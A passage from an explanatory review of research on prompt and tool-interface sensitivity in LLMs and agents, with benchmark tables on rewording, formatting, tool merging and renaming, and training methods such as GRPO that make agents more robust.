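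The judge seems reliable for this job. Three students graded 3,600 of the replies by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92), though less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67). Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, except that the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when it graded itself and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded it. Judges can also be sensitive to their own prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict on 2 of 10 questions for one model and 3 of 10 for another. But that test was tiny, and its judges had to pick the better of two answers, which leaves more room for opinion than checking a reply against a reference.

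### Stable averages and unstable answers

The students' grading also shows how often individual answers changed. For each benchmark, they graded one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The last column gives the share of questions on which the 12 replies were all correct or all wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
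| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the model was right, although Hua and colleagues present the figures above as evidence that templates hardly matter. The models always chose their most probable next word, so little of this should be random variation between runs. On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, which may explain some of the changes there. The table understates the instability, since a model that gives different wrong answers to a question counts as consistent.

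The averages stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a test has n questions, and a new template turns b right answers into wrong ones and c wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, but the share of questions whose result changes is (b + c)/n. If b and c are both 20 on a test of 1,000 questions, the score stays the same even though the results of 40 questions have changed.

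The figures for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge fit this pattern well. The agreement between templates beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, written κ) was 0.77, and the model's accuracy p was about 90%. The share of questions on which two templates disagree is then

d = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) ≈ 0.23 × 0.18 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. If answers to different questions change independently, the standard deviation of the average across templates is √(d/2n). For 1,000 questions, which is roughly the size of ARC-Challenge, that comes to 0.0046. The measured value was also 0.0046. This is a rough calculation, because κ comes from only 50 questions. Still, a standard deviation of 0.005 is about what one would expect from a model for which each change of template alters the correctness of 4% of its answers. A test four times as long would halve the standard deviation, and the model would be no more consistent.

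A workflow depends on the individual answers. The customer whose refund the shop wrongly refuses gains nothing from another customer's wrong refusal turning into a correct payment. If a change of template altered 4% of the outcomes at each of five steps, and the steps were independent, about 19% of runs would contain at least one altered step. Refund decisions aren't science questions, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The results for GPQA Diamond suggest that difficult cases change most often, in which case a date check should be fairly safe and a borderline claim of damage less so. (Agents, whose early replies affect their later ones, need separate tests, which the next section covers.)

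### Typos, padding and single characters

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and a wider range of edits. It applied four groups of edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks: damage to words (such as typos or stray spaces), padding (such as quotation marks at the start and end), added text (such as a persona or an emotional phrase), and paraphrases. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the worst edit in each group.

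| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The last column mostly supports Hua and colleagues. Every model except GPT-5 lost little or no accuracy on paraphrased questions, though an LLM wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read. Damaged words lowered every model's accuracy, but the damage was severe, since each word had a 50% chance of getting typos at the default setting. Having Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy but barely changed its sensitivity to the three most harmful kinds of word damage, which lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

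Some of these drops probably come from the grading. The models had to put their answer inside a tag, and a fixed rule extracted only the text inside it. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below the roughly 25% that guessing would give on most of these benchmarks, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the rule could extract. On a separate programming test, models copied the damage into their code, producing lines like "return numbe r", which doesn't run.

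Romanou and colleagues also measured changes in individual answers. They recorded each answer as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and split the variance of these results in two:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item comes from some questions being consistently harder than others. V_prompt comes from the same question being answered correctly under some edits and incorrectly under others, and it equals half the chance that two randomly drawn edits give different results. V_prompt made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and any randomness between runs counts as sensitivity. The same calculation using Hua and colleagues' kappa values gives 19% to 30%, depending on the benchmark. The two papers' figures for individual answers differ less than their nearly opposite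 conclusions suggest, especially considering that Brittlebench used harsher edits.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reports much larger swings from a smaller change. Its experiments varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, with 30 candidates such as a comma, a hash sign or a new line. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores of four open models each varied by 16 to 29 points. GPT-4o's score varied by 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with a question mark. Most separators gave GPT-4o fairly similar scores. Its mean was 69% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for about 60% of the variance.

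Grading may explain part of this too. The scores come from lm-evaluation-harness, a standard software package that typically grades by fixed rules. Gemma-2 averaged 61% on ARC-Challenge in this set-up and 90% under the judge used by Hua and colleagues. That 29-point gap is far larger than the 10 points between the best and worst characters for Gemma-2 on the same benchmark, though the two set-ups differ in more than grading.

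The models may also have failed to detect where one example ended and the next began. Adding a line that named the separator raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a common-sense test from 30% to 58%. An operator can make this fix in a minute once someone has noticed the problem.

### An explanation from inside the model

Better grading can't explain why an individual answer changes when the meaning of the prompt doesn't. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and transforms it layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Suppose that two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives an approximate limit on how much the prediction can change:

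|change in log-probability of the next token| ≤ (steepness at h₀) × (distance from h₀ to h₁).

Liu and Chu found that the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew through the layers. In Llama 3.2-3B, it went from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The steepness fell over the same layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. If the model had brought these prompts close together, its predictions for them would have had to be nearly equal.

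The account fits some of the other evidence. Typos moved the hidden state further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least, much as in Brittlebench. Reordering the words in a template moved it further than replacing a word with a synonym, and this comparison is the closest the work comes to testing structural sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, so the distance appears to play a causal role.

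The high limit in the mathematics allows a large change but doesn't produce one. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only when the distance is small, and the main finding is that the distance becomes large. Liu and Chu contrast their result with an image classifier that pulls pictures of the same kind together, but for the classifier they scaled every list of numbers to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do this for the language model, and some of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and looked at one token at a time.

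*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports results from 50 open models. It breaks a model's output score into contributions from combinations of input words, and finds that small edits can change these contributions sharply even when the output stays the same. Larger models and models with more fine-tuning were less sensitive by this measure. Sclar and colleagues found that size doesn't eliminate sensitivity, which is compatible with size reducing it.

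### How far the scoring objection reaches

Hua and colleagues make a good case against citing the 76-point figure as evidence of how well current models understand reworded questions. Much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work came from how answers were graded. With a sensible grader, average accuracy changes little across ordinary templates.

The objection is weaker for workflows than for benchmarks, because a model's output in a workflow often goes to another program. The refund code needs a yes or no about the damage. If a new template leads the model to reply "the handle had come off", a judge would mark that as correct, but the program may be unable to use it. Strict matching is then a fair test of whether the system works. Probability ranking is harder to defend on these grounds, since it doesn't test what the model would have written.

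The objection also doesn't resolve whether models are sensitive to prompt topology. All 12 multiple-choice templates put the question before the options and keep the options in the same order. None has steps to carry out, so a model could do equally well on all 12 and still fail to follow the steps of a jumping prompt in order. RIFT already used an LLM judge (though it matched answers by position), so strict matching of wording can't explain its gap between linear and jumping prompts. Paying a refund before checking the date is also an error, however the model words the confirmation.

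## The Princeton reliability study: agents given rephrased tasks

The twelve-template study tested models that answer one question at a time. Rewording a task could harm an agent more, because it builds on its early replies, or less, if it notices its mistake along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the effect of rewording on agents as part of a wider study of 15 models. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026, so the study covers much more recent models than RIFT does.

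### Two benchmarks, disturbed in three ways

The study tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches a short reference answer. The study used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation split. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talking to a simulated customer, following a written policy and using tools to change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

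The Princeton study planned five runs of each original task to see how much an agent varies when the task stays the same. It then altered the tasks in three ways.

GPT-4o paraphrased each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up the casual style in later messages.

To change the formats, code renamed fields and parameters ("flight_number" became "flightNumber"), rewrote dates and times, and wrapped the tools' responses in an extra layer. On GAIA, the format changes also altered the question itself, for example by putting it in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you".

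Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, however, the code around the tool then retries up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the agent sees an error only if all three retries fail. That happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, so an agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one error.

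### How the robustness scores work

Prompt robustness and environment robustness are both ratios of accuracies:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

R_env = min(Acc_pert / Acc₀, 1)

Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy on the original tasks, Acc_para is its accuracy on the paraphrased ones, and Acc_pert is its accuracy with changed formats. An agent that drops from 50% to 40% scores 0.8. Because the score is capped at 1, an agent that improves scores the same as one that stays level. Fault robustness uses the same formula with the accuracy under faults.

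Dividing by Acc₀ is meant to separate robustness from ability, so that a weak agent doesn't score badly just for being weak.

### Paraphrases did more damage than changed formats, mostly on GAIA

On GAIA, the asymmetry is clear. In the figures on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the median agent kept 82% of its accuracy under paraphrase, but all of it under changed formats and all of it under faults. Scores for paraphrase ran from 0.66 to 1.00, and those for changed formats only from 0.91 to 1.00. Fault scores were 0.95 or higher except for one agent at 0.62. Rabanser and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive, since agents that cope with technical failures still stumble over casual rewording. (The retries in the wrapper make the result for faults less surprising.)

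Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists the accuracies of the four Gemini models, so we can compare generations. The last column is each model's accuracy multiplied by the share lost.

| Model | Accuracy on GAIA | Faults | Changed formats | Paraphrases | Points lost to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 14.5 |
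| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9.5 |

Both newer models have better paraphrase scores than their predecessors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro loses slightly more percentage points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and its score is better only because it starts from a higher accuracy. The Flash models improved on both measures. Across all 15 agents, the five most accurate average 0.88 for paraphrase and the five least accurate average 0.77, but there are plenty of exceptions. The agent with the fourth-highest accuracy scores 0.77, and one that solves only 34% of the tasks scores 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues describe the latest frontier models as showing "modest improvements", which seems about right.

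The asymmetry is much weaker on τ-bench. The table applies robustness scores to each agent's accuracy. The scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku*.

| Model | Original tasks | Paraphrased | Changed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | no loss | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | no loss | 19% |

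GPT-5.5 lost more from changed formats than from paraphrase, but all these losses are tiny in absolute terms. There are only 26 tasks, so each is worth nearly 4 points. GPT-5.2 lost the equivalent of two tasks to paraphrase and slightly less than two to changed formats, and that difference is far too small to tell which hurts it more.

Earlier figures from the study's preprint include larger losses from both paraphrase and changed formats. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept only 74% of its accuracy under paraphrase but lost none under changed formats, according to Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Another agent, on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.72 for changed formats and 1.00 for paraphrase.

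### Why GAIA suffers more

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the task leaves the agent. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a misreading can do only limited damage. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, find different pages and build its later steps on them. They conclude that an agent that looks robust in a controlled setting may be fragile when the environment doesn't constrain the path to a solution.

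This is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that one mistake can spoil everything after it. But the study didn't test it separately, and the benchmarks differ in other ways. A τ-bench agent can ask the customer what he meant, while a GAIA agent has only the question, and an answer that is slightly off counts as wrong.

The paraphrases may also have changed some of the questions. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, using the most recent census data. One paraphrase names Paris, which removes part of the reasoning the agent has to do, and asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. In another example, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, a customer's three checked bags become "three total", which omits that the bags are checked and might matter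 if the airline charges for checked bags. The only filtering that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and paraphrases of fewer than ten characters, so a paraphrase that lost a condition would not be removed.

It is unclear how often the paraphrases lost details. The changed-format results give some reason to worry. Lower case and stray courtesies in the question had very little effect on the agents' GAIA results, so untidy typing alone probably doesn't explain a score of 0.7. Lost details may explain part of it, and they would affect GAIA most because its answers often depend on exact conditions. Checking the paraphrases by hand and recomputing the scores on those that kept their meaning would test this with fairly little work.

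### What a perfect score can hide

Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks. When the tasks are rephrased, it fails 15 of those 70 but completes 15 that it failed before. Its accuracy is still 70%, so R_prompt = 70/70 = 1.0, although 30 of the 100 tasks changed outcome. The same cancellation kept average accuracy steady across the twelve templates. An agent can therefore score 1.0 and still fail a customer's request because it was worded as "end my plan".

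A ratio is also not very informative when an agent fails most tasks. Claude 3 Haiku completes about one task in five on τ-bench, but its paraphrase score there is perfect, so ranking agents by that score alone would place it level with GPT-5.5.

Counting the tasks that change outcome would be better, but some would change without any rephrasing. Outcome consistency, another of the study's metrics, gives an idea of how many. It is the average over tasks of

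(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of identical runs in which the agent completed the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5 scores 0.829 on τ-bench.

Converting that to a number of tasks depends on how many times each task was run. The paper reports five runs, but an accuracy of 79.5% doesn't correspond to any whole number of successes in 130 runs (26 × 5). It does correspond to 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task. With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree and 1/9 if they don't, so an overall score of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks. On average, two identical runs disagreed on about 13% of the tasks.

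In the example with 100 tasks, an agent like this would get a different outcome on about 13 even without rephrasing. The new wording would cause the other 17 or so changes. The prompt score doesn't show either number, but anyone with the task-by-task results could compute both.

### The same actions in a different order

The study also compared the trajectories of identical runs, using two scores. The distributional score looks at how often each type of action occurs:

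C_d = 1 − average JSD(pᵢ, pⱼ).

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of each action type in runs i and j, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the runs have no action type in common. The sequential score also takes account of order:

C_s = 1 − average [d(aᵢ, aⱼ) / max(|aᵢ|, |aⱼ|)].

The Levenshtein distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence keeps the result between 0 and 1. Both averages cover all pairs of runs of the same task.

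On GAIA, the distributional scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 and the sequential scores from 0.53 to 0.79. All 15 agents scored higher on distribution than on sequence. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.82 on distribution and 0.61 on sequence. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where it scored 0.88 and 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" because agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order. The researchers take it as a sign of a basic limitation in planning.

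The direction of that gap isn't evidence for the claim, because the formulas guarantee it. Every mismatch in the action counts takes at least one edit to repair, so C_d can never be lower than C_s. Only the size of the gap can be informative, and it depends on the length of the runs as well as the order of actions. If one run does a lookup and then a payment, and another does two lookups and then two payments, each action has the same share in both runs and C_d is 1. But turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible four, so C_s is 0.5, even though lookup comes before payment in both. Agents on GAIA varied a lot in how much work they did on the same task, so differences in length may account for a good part of the gap.

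C_s also doesn't distinguish harmless changes of order from dangerous ones. Suppose a refund takes four actions: look up the order, ask about damage, ask the manager, pay. An agent that asks about damage before it looks up the order is two edits away from this sequence. So is an agent that pays first and then does the rest in the normal order. Both score 0.5, though only the second paid without approval. A company would learn more by checking directly whether approval came before payment.

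Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can take several routes may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where flexibility matters more than auditing.

### How close this comes to testing structure

The trajectory scores compare the order of agents' actions across runs with the same prompt, so they don't measure sensitivity to prompt structure. The study's other main results also provide little evidence about it.

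The paper gives reordered data fields as an example of what environment robustness should cover. Its detailed protocol lists renamed fields, new date formats, extra wrapping and changes of nesting, but the only reordering is of bullet points on GAIA. The paraphrase generator had a "medium" setting that reorders the information in a request, but the reported results use the setting with typos and fragments. Even the medium setting would only rearrange facts, such as putting a flight's date before its destination, and not the steps of a procedure.

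τ-bench comes closest to the refund workflow, because its agents have to follow a policy. None of the three disturbances changes how the policy is laid out. A good paraphrase score there means that the agent copes with customers who write carelessly, and it might still lose its place if the airline moved its rule on cancellations to the end of the document. The same benchmark could test this. An experimenter could keep the customers and tools, shuffle the sections of the policy or write it as a jumping prompt, and run each version several times.

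The study provides evidence that agents built on 2026 models are still sensitive to something in the prompt, at least on open-ended tasks. That counts against assuming that better models have already solved all problems of this kind. The τ-bench results are more reassuring for businesses with a narrow procedure, since GPT-5.5 did no worse on paraphrased tasks. But an airline or shop may have a more basic problem with wrong amounts in charges and refunds, which were the most common policy violation a GPT-4o judge found in the τ-bench runs across all models.

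Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and say that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results. They plan to test coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in its output. Agents with ordinary settings may therefore be less reliable than these scores suggest. They also note that their format changes do not include larger interface changes, such as a new version of a tool.

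### Would more capable models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, even though an agent that completes every task is also consistent. They reply to the objection that capable enough models will be reliable by saying that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can behave very differently. A company can send the failing tasks to a person if an agent always fails on the same identifiable 20%, but not if it fails on a different 20% each time.

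They also expect the gap to last, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. This part of the reply is weaker, because a shop's refund policy doesn't get harder when a new model comes out. An agent could become nearly perfect at that one procedure while still failing much of the latest benchmark. The objection might eventually be right about consistency for a fixed and fairly simple workflow.

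Even an agent with 100% accuracy would have to be tested for robustness, because an agent that scores perfectly on one wording and layout can still fail on another. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores before they release an agent, but a score for paraphrased customer requests would be the wrong one to rely on for a company that often edits its procedures.

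## Changed tool interfaces, and training agents to tolerate them

The format changes in the Princeton study were mild and barely reduced agents' performance on GAIA. Companies also make bigger changes, such as merging, splitting and renaming tools, usually for engineering reasons. An agent then has to do the same job through different calls.

### One refund, several sets of tools

Suppose the shop gives its agent separate tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and refusing a refund. To refund $40 on order 8812, the agent writes the first call below. The other calls make the same refund after a change to the interface.

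```
# separate tools
{"name": "pay_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 8812, "amount": 40}}
# one broad tool
{"name": "refunds", "arguments": {"operation": "pay", "order_id": 8812, "amount": 40}}
# narrower tools, one for each price range
{"name": "pay_refund_up_to_200", "arguments": {"order_id": 8812, "amount": 40}}
# renamed tool
{"name": "tool_7", "arguments": {"order_id": 8812, "amount": 40}}
# renamed key
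{"name": "pay_refund", "args": {"order_id": 8812, "amount": 40}}
```

The shop could also require several calls to make the payment, so that the agent opens a transaction, enters the order number and the amount separately, and then commits it. The customer gets $40 whichever interface the shop uses.

### How far success moves

Liu, Tan and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote 168 basic operations in 12 domains, such as thermostats and calendars, and 2,748 requests that each need one to six of these operations. They then used code to turn the original tools into 31 alternative sets.

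A new tool set was tested for equivalence by translating the correct actions for a task into calls to the new tools, running the calls and translating the result back. The set passed only if this recovered the original actions and the same final state. About 50,000 such checks found three bugs before the evaluation and none afterwards.

Nine open-weight models were tested on all 32 sets, and two models available through paid services, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, were tested on 13. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. Switching between equivalent tools changed the success rate of each paid model by 32 percentage points, so newer models still have the problem.

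Merging a whole domain into one tool had the least consistent effects, because the results depended on how the merged tool took its arguments. The flat form lists the arguments of every operation side by side. The nested form has an operation name and one object containing the arguments. The union form has a separate object for each operation, and the model fills in only one. The table gives success rates in percent.

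| Model | Original tools | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 36 | 32 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | 75 | 43 | 54 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | 83 | 20 | 82 |

A developer who tested only Gemma-4-12B would choose the union form, which is nearly useless with Qwen3-4B. No general rule about tidy tool design would have predicted this. Liu and colleagues found that running about 100 real requests on each candidate set ranked the sets fairly well for a given model, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the full results. Short test instructions that didn't come from the real tasks gave correlations of 0.57 or below.

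Smaller edits were mostly harmless. Removing descriptions, reordering parameters or packing them into an object changed success rates by at most 4 points on any of the nine models. Replacing tool names with meaningless strings halved Qwen2.5-7B's success rate but lowered the other models' rates by at most 3 points, since the descriptions were still available.

Much of the loss from merging came from calls in the wrong form. When Liu and colleagues reran the flat merged set and executed invalid calls whose meaning was clear, Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points, almost returning to its original score. The model had been choosing the right action and values but using the action's old name. An operator could recover that loss with a few lines of code that accept the old names.

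### Equivalent does not mean equally easy

The equivalence check proves that both tool sets can reach the same result, but one can still be harder to use. An average request takes about 12 calls with the transaction set, instead of 3. Qwen3-4B succeeds on 77% of requests with the original tools. If each call had the same independent chance of failing, its success rate over 12 calls would fall to about 32%. The measured rate was 28%, so the extra calls might explain nearly all of the drop, even if the model had no particular trouble with the new interface.

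This estimate is crude because a call that enters one value should be easier than a call that enters three. Qwen2.5-32B also lost nothing on the transaction set. The merged tools are better evidence of sensitivity to the interface, since each action still takes one call.

Liu and colleagues also counted a request as successful if the agent took the right actions in any order, so their scores would not show when an agent pays before asking for approval.

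They also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. On BFCL, a test of function calling, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 73% to 6% with fully merged tools, although the same change had lowered its score on the synthetic tasks by one point. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. Unlike most real systems, it dropped invalid calls without returning an error message, so the model had no chance to correct itself.

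One small experiment in the appendix comes close to testing prompt topology. Liu and colleagues moved a policy rule from the system prompt to the description of the tool it governs, and Qwen3-4B's success over 160 tasks didn't change. Replacing one lookup with a chain of three lowered success by 86 points, and showing the agent only the actions currently allowed raised it by 9. In this test, the number of dependent steps mattered much more than where the rule was placed.

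### Meanings or memorised names

Companies often fine-tune a small model on recordings of a stronger model doing a task. This raises the small model's benchmark score, but the score doesn't show whether the model learned what the tools do or just memorised the calls. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by renaming the actions in 16 environments from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym. They used synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other, and kept the actions' descriptions and behaviour the same.

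On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-14b scored 61 points with the tool interface's original names, 4 when synonyms replaced them, and 3 when symbols did. This model was trained on recordings that used the original names. GPT-3.5, which Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune, scored 46 with the original names and more than 50 with each set of replacements.

Those two models differ in many ways besides fine-tuning. The AgentGym results are a fairer comparison because Gu and colleagues tested the same models before and after training. The table shows scores on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

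| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma3-12b, before | 22.5 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemma3-12b, after | 46 | 31.5 | 13 |

Fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B slightly better with the names it had seen and much worse with any others. A company that checked only the first column would think the training had worked. Gemma3-12b learned something more general. It still beat its earlier score with synonyms, but it lost half of that score with symbols.

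The pattern has exceptions. On BabyAI, a grid-world task, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did about as well with new names as with old ones. Renaming can also hurt other models. GPT-5-mini fell from 36 to 1 on WebShop when symbols replaced the names. Gu and colleagues argue that renaming doesn't generally make tasks harder, which holds for most of their environments but probably not for WebShop.

### A reversed order of tools

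Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as an agent with each method on simple questions about places and calculations, then altered the tools.

Renaming the key "arguments" to "args" or "parameters" did little harm to either the supervised or the reinforcement-learning model. Changes of meaning were harder to handle. In one test, a familiar tool kept its name but had a new description that forbade its use. The supervised model often called it anyway, and did so more often with more training. In another, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1, and the supervised model tended to keep using 0.5. The reinforcement-learning model did better in both tests.

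Both models failed when the order of the tools changed. In training, tool A always supplied what tool B needed. In the test, the documentation now required B to come first, but both models often kept to the old order. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the structural problem in RIFT, although RIFT's models drifted back to the order on the page, while these agents went back to an order from training that was no longer on the page.

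Before fine-tuning, reversing the dependency lowered the model's accuracy by only 8.5 points, compared with 28 points after 800 steps of supervised training. Together with the ALFWorld scores, this suggests that narrow training causes much of the sensitivity.

### Training on varied tools

An obvious remedy is to vary the tools during training. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B and 2,000 requests, using either the original tools alone or a rotation of seven sets. They compared supervised training with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which works as follows:

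1. The model attempts the same request several times (eight in this study).
2. The environment gives each attempt a reward, here for correct actions, with penalties for spurious ones.
3. The algorithm compares each reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄ and standard deviation s, giving an advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s.
4. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

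They also tried the simpler fix of adding one sentence to the prompt that explains how to call the tools. The table gives success rates in percent. "Discovery" is a set in which the agent must first ask which operations exist.

| Tool set | Untrained | One-sentence instruction | Supervised, seven sets | GRPO, original tools only | GRPO, seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | – | 69 | 82 | 81 |
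| Merged, flat | 36 | 64 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Transaction | 28 | 34 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Discovery | 7 | 52 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

GRPO on varied tools gave the best results and did not reduce performance on the original ones. Supervised training on the same variety also restored performance on the difficult sets, but scores on the original tools fell by 8 points. Training on the original tools alone did not fix most of the problem. The one-sentence instruction worked surprisingly well on two of the sets for a method that requires no training, and most operators should try it first.

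Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested a wider range of disturbances and based each on a documented failure, often one described in a bug report from a public software project. They describe tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses actions without seeing the full state of its environment. Their 22 types of disturbance fall into four groups according to the part of the process they affect. The examples below use the refund agent, and the drops are rough averages over 21 models.

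| Part affected | Types | Example | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The customer's request contains typos | under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | A second tool is also called "pay_refund" but has the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | 6 | A rival tool has "Fast" in its name, though its description lists a higher cost | about 40 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout or another error | about 30 points |

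Larger models scored higher on undisturbed tasks, but their scores didn't reliably drop less under disturbance. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to errors, while Qwen3-8B lost 29. Some of these disturbances change more than the form of the prompt. A misleading description, for example, gives the model false information, so acting on it doesn't show sensitivity to layout.

Zhou and colleagues trained with domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which engineers vary the friction or lighting in a simulator so that the real world looks like one more variation. They took about 4,000 training tasks, disturbed each one using the first three groups, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on them with GRPO. They left out runtime errors to see whether the benefits would extend to them. The next table shows accuracy in percent, converted from their reported drops.

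| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Undisturbed | Misleading names and descriptions | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 61 | 16 | 37 |
| Supervised, clean tasks | 60 | 16 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean tasks | 64 | 19 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed tasks | 64 | 31 | 41 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that their recipe closed 27% of the gap caused by errors without training on errors. The baseline for that figure is reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which had made the model perform worse after errors than it originally did. The gain over the original model is only about 4 points, so much of the apparent transfer only undoes harm from narrow training. The gain over the original model is larger on misleading names and descriptions, at 15 points, though the model still failed more than two thirds of those tasks.

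The recipe also doesn't replace a better model. Across all disturbances, the 3B model trained with it scored 46%, while Qwen3-14B scored 53% without any such training.

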